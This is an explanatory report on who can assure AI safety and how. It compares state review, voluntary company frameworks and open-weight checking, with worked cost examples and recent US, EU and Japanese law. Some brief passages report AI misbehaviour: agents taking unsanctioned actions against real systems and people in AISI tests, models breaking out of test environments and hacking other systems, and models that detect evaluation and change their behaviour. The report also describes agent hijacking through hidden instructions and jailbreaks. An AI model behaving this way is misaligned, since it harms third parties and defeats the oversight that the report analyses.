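# State review, voluntary industry standards and open-source checking as ways to assure AI safety

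## What it means to assure AI safety, and who can do it

AI safety assurance means collecting evidence that an artificial intelligence system is safe enough for a stated use, and having someone judge that evidence. Companies that build AI systems, government institutes, hired auditors and independent researchers all do this work. Much of the argument over who should do it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most advanced of their time. Many products run on the same frontier model, so a fault in the model can affect all of them. Some people want a public authority to review these models, some would rely on safety practices that the companies write for themselves, and others want developers to publish their models so that anyone can inspect them.

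### A claim, the evidence for it, and a judge

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems", whether the developer, the company using the system or a third party does the work. Older industries have a stricter form of the same idea, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". That limit is important for AI because nobody can test whether a model is safe in general. A model that is safe as a spelling tutor may be unsafe once it can read a company's email and send replies.

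Such a claim also goes out of date. Developers change frontier models often, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems with physical bodies, recommends that an assurance case name the exact version of the system, the tasks and conditions it covers, and the changes that should trigger restrictions or new tests.

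The same paper distinguishes verification from evaluation, which people often confuse. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, while evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation. If a company states that it tested whether a model would help with biological weapons, verification can confirm that the company ran the test, but it takes an evaluation to find out whether the model gives such help.

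Someone must then decide whether the evidence is good enough, which requires a standard. Many existing rules don't set one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in places that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. It found 136 provisions on evaluation, the great majority of which specified a kind of test but not what result would count as failing it.

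### What counts as a failure

Four kinds of failure come up repeatedly in disputes over AI safety. The most familiar is harmful output, such as false medical advice or instructions for a crime. Models often refuse direct requests for such output but produce it in response to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal.

A model can have a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it. Testers look for skill at breaking into computer systems, for instance, or knowledge that would help someone make a chemical weapon. A more informative version of such a test, known as human uplift testing, measures how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Schwab and colleagues found human uplift testing in only two of the instruments they mapped.

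Insecure agents are another group. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that turn the agent against its user. Lastly, a system may act against its developers' intent without an attacker. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

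Brundage and colleagues use a wider list, which includes the theft of a model or of user data and social effects such as addiction to AI. Legislators also differ, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. US state bills on frontier AI define catastrophe by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the European Union also counts violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. Two reviewers using these different definitions would report different numbers of failures for the same model.

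### Catching a failure and preventing harm

Preventing harm takes more than a test that finds failures. The result has to reach someone who is able and willing to act on it in time, by changing the system, restricting it or keeping it off the market. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a theory that divides accountability into information, debate and judgment. A test by itself supplies only the information, which comes from somebody observing the conduct. The responsible party then has to justify that conduct, and a body with authority can impose consequences.

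Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European Union's AI Office can act on its findings. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

But formal power is not always necessary. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems before release and that the developers then dealt with them. Both bodies tested by agreement with the companies. The developers had reasons of their own to fix the faults, so these cases are weak evidence about what happens when a fix is expensive or a company disputes the finding.

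Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate AI companies and give them guidance, but carries no penalties. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), some companies did not cooperate with inquiries under the law. Draft changes to the law would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. A company would face a penalty for ignoring the state's demands or orders, but not for neglecting safety in itself.

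Prevention can also fail because the problem is discovered too late. In AISI's nineteen cases, the testers learned of the behaviour because the agents had already acted on something real.

### Three approaches and four questions

In state review, a public authority sets or runs the test and can delay, restrict or withdraw a system. A voluntary industry standard is a safety practice that companies write or adopt themselves, with no legal penalty for dropping it. In open-source checking, outsiders who have the model or code inspect and test it without needing the developer's permission. This usually depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run.

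Four questions bring out the differences. The table gives each approach in its pure form.

| | State review | Voluntary industry standard | Open-source checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The authority, or experts it appoints | The company or an industry body | Anyone |
| Who runs it? | The authority, or a tester it accepts | The company or a tester it hires | Anyone with the skill and the computers |
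| Who sees the result? | The authority, which may or may not publish it | The company, which chooses what to publish | Whoever the tester tells, often everyone |
| Who can stop a release? | The authority | The company | Nobody, once copies of the model have spread |

AI companies currently largely decide what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes this to privileged information, because the developers have the data, the logs and access to the model. Government rules often leave this arrangement in place. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 90 provide for self-assessment, 30 allow for an independent third party, and some provide for both.

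Outside testers without the weights work under the developer's terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that many rigorous audits need more access than typing questions and reading answers, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Open weights give testers the fuller access these audits need, but not authority over the developer. If testers warn of a problem after thousands of people have downloaded the model, those copies can't be recalled.

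The major regimes sit at different points in this scheme:

- China requires a procedure called filing, in which authorities assess and record a public generative AI service before its launch.
- The United States relies on voluntary government access to new frontier models, although, as CSIS notes, it also used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.
- The European Union makes developers of the riskiest models test them, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).
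- Japan combines government testing with guidance, and Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that a government panel has outlined a bill to strengthen the state's powers.

These approaches overlap in practice. The European developer usually runs its own tests, while a public authority can punish it. AISI is a state body, but it tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot block them, so its work belongs partly with the voluntary standards. As a customer, Japan's government also sets testing requirements that apply only to suppliers of generative AI to public bodies. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", which suggests that the legal text alone is a poor guide to how much force a rule has. Some people favour a deliberate mixture, in which companies write safety standards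 and the law penalises them for breaking their own commitments.

### Yardsticks for comparing reviewers

A fair comparison needs to count the failures a reviewer catches, the failures it misses and the safe systems it wrongly holds back. It also needs to record how long the review takes, what it costs and whether the findings lead to fixes.

A reviewer's catches are easier to observe than its misses or the safe systems it wrongly blocks. Reviewers tend to publicise what they catch. A miss comes to light only if harm follows and someone traces it to the model. A wrongly blocked system leaves hardly any evidence of the mistake, since nobody sees how it would have behaved. A long list of catches may therefore come from a skilled reviewer or from one that objects to nearly everything.

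Some kinds of review take much longer than others. The UK government cites a survey of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the expense. Evaluators of frontier models, by contrast, complain that developers often give them days with a model when they want weeks. A longer review finds more problems, but it also keeps a useful product from its users for longer.

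Reviewing AI safety takes resources from the reviewer as well as the company. The European Union's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Greater certainty requires more resources. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels the auditor takes more of the company's information on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

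### An invented example

In this invented example, developers submit 100 models for review, and 10 of them are dangerous. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the 90 safe ones, and every flag stops a release. The reviewer therefore stops 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, so more than half of the 17 stopped models are safe. But only 2 of the 83 released models are dangerous, compared with 10 of 100 without review.

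Whether that is a good record depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. This reviewer is moderate. A lenient one might miss 5 dangerous models and hold back 3 safe ones, while a strict one might miss 1 and hold back 27. If each false alarm does one unit of harm, the total harm from a reviewer's errors is the number of safe models held back plus the number of misses multiplied by the harm of each miss.

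| Reviewer | Misses | Safe models held back | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 3 | 8 | 53 | 253 |
| Moderate | 2 | 9 | 11 | 29 | 109 |
| Strict | 1 | 27 | 28 | 37 | 77 |

Of these three reviewers, the lenient one produces the smallest total loss when a miss counts as less than 2 units, the moderate one between 2 and 18, and the strict one above 18. Above 63 units, blocking all 100 models would produce an even smaller loss. A person could reasonably want the lenient reviewer for a chatbot that is sometimes rude and the strict one for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

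People who agree on how much weight to give misses and false alarms can still disagree about how common dangerous models are. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous and the reviewers' error rates stay the same, the moderate reviewer is worth its extra false alarms only when a miss is weighted at more than 22 units, up from 2.

The catch rate is also uncertain. Rost points to recent models that detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, an ability called evaluation awareness. If this ability cut the moderate reviewer's catch rate from 80 to 50 percent, misses would rise from 2 to 5, false alarms would not fall, and the reviewer might not notice the change.

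So far every flag has stopped a release. Suppose instead that the moderate reviewer can only advise, and developers follow half of its warnings, whether or not the warnings are right. It still catches 8 dangerous models, but developers release 4 of them along with the 2 it missed, for a total of 6, and hold back 4 or 5 safe ones. The lenient reviewer is a worse tester, but if it has the power to stop what it flags, it gets a better result on both counts, with 5 dangerous models released and 3 safe ones held back.

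## The case for review by the state

Advocates of state review argue that an AI company has too little reason to hold back its own dangerous model, and that only the state can make it do so. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter asking the US Senate for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards written by the government rather than the companies.

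### Harm that the developer does not pay for

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. If a model helps a criminal shut down a power grid, most of the victims will never have dealt with the developer. Courts can order the developer to pay damages. In theory that is enough, because a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would keep adding precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented.

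Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists reasons why liability can fail to deter companies from taking risks. A company can't pay out more than it owns, it may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. A test that cuts the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the company. If the test costs $100 million, a company that considers only its own finances will skip it, even if the courts work perfectly.

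The argument is weaker for everyday faults. Trout finds that market pressure reinforces liability when the risks are small or when a product harms the people who bought it. Customers can stop using a chatbot that gives them bad advice, but people who depend on the power grid don't have that choice.

### Free riding, with two firms

Free-riding means benefiting from a precaution that someone else pays for. Trout gives two ways this can happen in AI. One company's safety research can help its rivals, and a disaster at any one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, just as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the reputation of nuclear power.

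In this invented example, firms A and B each decide whether to run a long safety test before launch. Each test costs the firm that runs it $60 million and reduces the expected losses from an industry-wide scandal by $80 million, or $40 million for each firm. In the last column of the table, a firm that tests alone also launches late and loses $30 million of business to its rival.

| Firm A | Firm B | A's result from free riding alone | A's result if customers also switch |
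|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | +$20 million | +$20 million |
| Skips | Tests | +$40 million | +$70 million |
| Tests | Skips | −$20 million | −$50 million |
| Skips | Skips | 0 | 0 |

Firm A earns $20 million more by skipping the test, whatever firm B does, and competition for customers raises that to $50 million. B faces the same choice, so both skip the test and gain nothing, although each would have gained $20 million if both had tested. If each test would also have prevented $100 million of harm to outsiders, then outsiders lose $200 million and the firms lose $40 million, for a total loss to society of $240 million.

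A law that fined a firm more than $50 million for skipping the test would reverse the decision and leave both firms better off. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring" for it. But a fine of $1 million a day would exceed the firm's gain only if the violation lasted more than 50 days.

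The result also depends on the numbers. If careful firms could charge $50 million more for a tested model, they would test even if no law required it. Two firms that deal with each other for years might also keep an agreement they would break if they met only once.

### Secret knowledge, access and the power to stop

A tester can find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon only if they know which of its answers are correct. The Atomic Energy Act classifies sensitive nuclear research (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025), so most company employees and outside researchers are not allowed to see the information they would need. Intelligence agencies also keep some methods of cyberattack secret. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have created a "secure testing and evaluation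 program" to supply Congress with evidence (AGORA, 2025).

Secret knowledge is a good reason to have government testers, but it doesn't show that they need a veto. CAISI and its British counterpart already test models by agreement with the developers.

The case for compulsory review rests more on access. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers object that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to reveal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that without mandatory disclosure, the government can't be confident that it knows what companies are building before they launch it. The institute faulted the 2025 bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. A model can do damage during internal use, before any customer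 has it. Jacobs referred to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

Private parties can discourage a release but can seldom prevent one. An insurer can refuse to cover a model, but the developer can release it uninsured unless the law makes insurance compulsory, which Trout suggests for catastrophic risks. Mark and Scher discuss approval regulation, in which a developer must show that its model is safe before releasing it, much as makers of drugs and aircraft must. They argue that governments have usually acted after a disaster, and that this may be too late for an AI system that is more capable than people and pursues the wrong goals. The case for requiring approval before release is weaker if early accidents are likely to be small and instructive.

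### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test | What would stop a model | Status |
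|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Lack of official approval | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A decision by the Commerce Secretary that it is unacceptably dangerous, or an emergency order | Discussion draft, early December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | A government order against a dangerous model | Revision of a bill that went to House committees on 23 July 2026 |

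The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced (Targeted News Service), comes closest to a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model still under review would stay off the market. Outside organisations would do the testing, which fits Schiff's earlier call for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act would give the state the largest role. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models before internal or public use, and the models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The draft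 has one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said in November that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act together. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July bill, which would have barred states from adding certain requirements. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, which contains no binding federal safety standards.

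The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan describes how a block would have worked under the July version. The largest developers would hire a government-licensed verification organisation. If the organisation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. A catastrophe meant a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control, that caused at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

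The verification organisation would also have judged whether a company's precautions were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But failing that test would not have been enough for an emergency order, which required the Secretary to find that a catastrophe was present or impending. A model that slowly made a disaster more likely could therefore have stayed on the market.

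If the regulator does nothing, a model cannot be released under the MONITOR Act but can be under the July FRONTIER Act. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore hold back more safe models under MONITOR and let through more dangerous ones under FRONTIER.

### Skill and speed

Critics doubt that officials can keep up with the companies they review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and a developer may launch if CAISI misses its deadline. Such a framework works only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to examine every frontier model in time.

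The institute also gives advocates a reply, because with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. MONITOR and FRONTIER instead rely on private testers, which brings in more people, but the regulator still needs experts who can recognise a poor test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the July bill for providing so little for this. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the head of the new office, although other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation.

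Making the rules may take longer than running the tests. Mark and Scher support approval regulation in principle but see the constraints on agency rulemaking as its largest legal obstacle. They also expect an AI scheme to be more agile than earlier approval systems, though this is only a hope at this stage. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and the July FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules. To address the delay, SAFE's drafters let the emergency power start almost at once. That would help with an obvious danger, but without the testing programme the government would be less likely to find a hidden one.

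### Capture, shared errors and abuse

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. Companies can also shape the law before a regulator exists. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than under existing law. This is evidence of lobbying, but it doesn't show that companies would capture an AI regulator.

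Advocates reply that companies have even more influence over a standard they write themselves. That is a fair reply, but the advocates' own proposals are also open to company influence. A tester hired by a developer may want to be hired again, and a government evaluator who works in a company's offices may hope for a job there. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verification organisations were independent of the industry.

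A single national reviewer could also make the same mistake with every model. Advocates can answer that state review needn't replace other checks, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act a floor on which states can build. How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If two reviewers like the moderate one in the earlier example made independent errors and either could block a model, together they would miss 4 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent, but they would hold back 19 percent of safe ones instead of 10 percent. If both used the same tests, the second would catch little that the first had missed.

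One objection to state review is that a government could abuse its power of approval to punish a company it dislikes or to win concessions on something else. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its GPT-5.6 model after officials had restricted two of Anthropic's models. The think tank is certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, though a company would have had good reason to notice.

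Supporters of legislation draw the opposite lesson from the same events. They argue that the government can already restrict a model, so a statute could require it to follow a procedure when it does. Under the July FRONTIER Act, any federal official seeking to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk could have done so only through the act's emergency orders. A broader licensing law such as MONITOR would give officials more decisions to make, and so more opportunities for abuse.

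### Safeguards against a bad reviewer

Published criteria would let a company see in advance what it has to prove, and let others notice if officials treated two similar models differently. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, senators asked the administration to explain its public process and standards for restricting a model. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. A regulator can publish the kind of danger it looks for and the level of risk it will not accept, but not every test, because a test loses its value once developers can train a model to pass it.

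Deadlines limit the damage from delay. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could have renewed a final order only by making a new finding. An approval system also needs a deadline for the decision, and lawmakers have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, developers are rewarded for having models that are hard to test, but if it is refused, the agency can block a model by doing nothing.

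The July bill would have required every order to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Congress would have received each order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power.

A developer could also have demanded a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and then gone to a federal court in Washington. Mark and Scher expect US courts to accept a carefully written approval law even if the courts treat AI models as speech, but they think Congress must first grant the power explicitly. Court review protects a company less against a short ban than a long one, because a 45-day order could expire before the judges rule, and a rival might have taken the market by then.

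### Conditions for the argument to succeed

The argument requires only that review prevent more harm than it causes, even if officials are no better at testing than the companies. The moderate reviewer stopped 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, this is better than no review if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 12 times, but the harm from a possible catastrophe easily exceeds either figure.

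The authority must also have power over the developers that matter. If firm B in the earlier example is in another country, a national law can make A test while B skips testing, and A loses $50 million. The public still benefits from A's test, but some customers move to the less careful firm. For this reason some advocates, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also want international agreements that let members check one another's compliance.

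Finally, the more reliably companies keep their own safety promises, the less state review adds. The calculation above assumed that companies would release all 10 dangerous models without it. If their own tests led them to withhold 5 of the 10, the same reviewer would stop only 4 more while still holding back 9 safe ones, and the threshold would double to about 2.3.

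## The case for voluntary industry standards, and how companies have kept them

Supporters of voluntary industry standards argue that companies can hold back their own dangerous models, and can do it faster and with better knowledge than a regulator. AI companies have made formal promises of this kind since 2023, so outsiders can now compare the promises with what the companies did.

### Knowledge, speed and experiment

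A developer's staff can test a model before anyone else can, starting during training. They can also run a version that rarely refuses requests, which shows what the model could do without its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded one evening that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in the company's own rules. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with new restrictions on its own use of the model. An outside reviewer could hardly have acted on those results so quickly.

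Companies can also correct a standard within weeks. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026, and readers then pointed out that one danger threshold could mean either that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress or only that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording on 2 April and revised the policy twice more by the end of May, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). By comparison, the July FRONTIER Act gave its regulator 180 days to write its main rules.

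Supporters also value the freedom to experiment, since nobody yet knows which precautions work best. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were "essentially chat interfaces" (Anthropic, 2026). They now browse the web, run code and operate computers. A detailed law written in 2023 might not have covered such agents. Companies have tried different methods, but each mostly applies its method to its own models, so this variety does not give any one model a second check.

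Voluntary practices can later become law. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such policies. Anthropic is judging its own influence, though the order of events fits its account. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first major pledges, called the pledges a good first step because they let policymakers see a prototype before writing a law.

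Voluntary testing also gives officials less power to abuse. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) warns that the conditions for government approval could expand from cyberattack risks to what a chatbot tells people about federal policy. Loesel, a policy analyst, proposes that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models since 2024, and other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026. But a month after Loesel wrote, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, so voluntary testing did not keep officials from using their other powers.

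Voluntary standards alone don't give a company a reason to spend money on safety when its rivals don't. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company's policy would push others to match it. For that to work, someone has to reward the more careful company. Customers might, for instance, pay more for a tested model.

### From danger threshold to release

Companies publish these promises in safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has four main parts: a danger threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision about release.

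OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its concern is severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

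Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages in making a weapon, from the idea to its release. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. It treats any single result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

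If a model crosses a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, match each one with a safeguard and measure how well the safeguard works. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model must have them even during development, and under the framework OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, then recommends whether to release the model. Senior management, which is also responsible for the company's revenue, has the final say and can reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

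Other companies' frameworks work in a similar way but set different thresholds. xAI counts a misuse event as catastrophic if it could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while Google DeepMind gives no number, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Thresholds have also proved hard to apply. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

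### The White House, Seoul and the Frontier Model Forum

The first major pledges to a government came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have testers attack their models to look for faults, a practice called red-teaming
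- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report faults
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House did not set up any way to monitor whether the companies did these things.

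In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made a more specific promise about severe risks. Each would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below them. Two of the signatories, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China (now Z.ai), had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

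Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, but each company still makes its own promises.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and searched for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole group settled the rest.

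OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. Apple, which had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged about 74 percent and the other companies about 41 percent. Membership may not explain this gap, because the Forum's members are some of the largest developers and the commitments suit their business better than that of a company that hardly builds models.

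Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. This matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

But the researchers gave a company zero on a promise whenever they found no adequate public evidence for it, even though the company might have kept the promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The scores therefore measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that kept 24 of the 30 promises but published evidence for only 15 would score 50 percent, the same as a company that kept 15 and published evidence for all of them.

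Companies' silence is easiest to excuse when it concerns security, because a detailed description of their protections could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues found public evidence that at least one company met each indicator on protecting model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

The method could also make companies look better than they were. Companies averaged 92 percent for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because many made no models that generate them and received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

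Vague promises are easy to keep. Google, Microsoft and Meta promised to reward reports of weaknesses without specifying which ones. All three received the point for including AI systems in their programmes that pay outsiders to report faults, but when Transformer examined the pledges in 2024, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that the programmes all excluded jailbreaks.

A company can also keep a promise but do the work badly, and a yes-or-no score may not show the difference. OpenAI had promised to test its models before release, and it did test GPT-4o. But according to a *Washington Post* report that Transformer cites, the company rushed the internal tests through in a week, and a whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

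### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager of Oxford. They graded the areas they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

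| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D− |
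| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D− |

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or surpass people. The other two areas, current harms and governance, count equally towards the overall grade.

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge, because it campaigns for regulation. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the institute's reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. Some indicators also reward agreement or cooperation with the institute. A company gains credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and for answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine companies didn't answer. But both indicators fall under information sharing,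 so they can't explain the poor grades for risk assessment.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, and said its customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection is reasonable for some of the safeguards, but a company can publish a safety framework whether or not it releases its weights.

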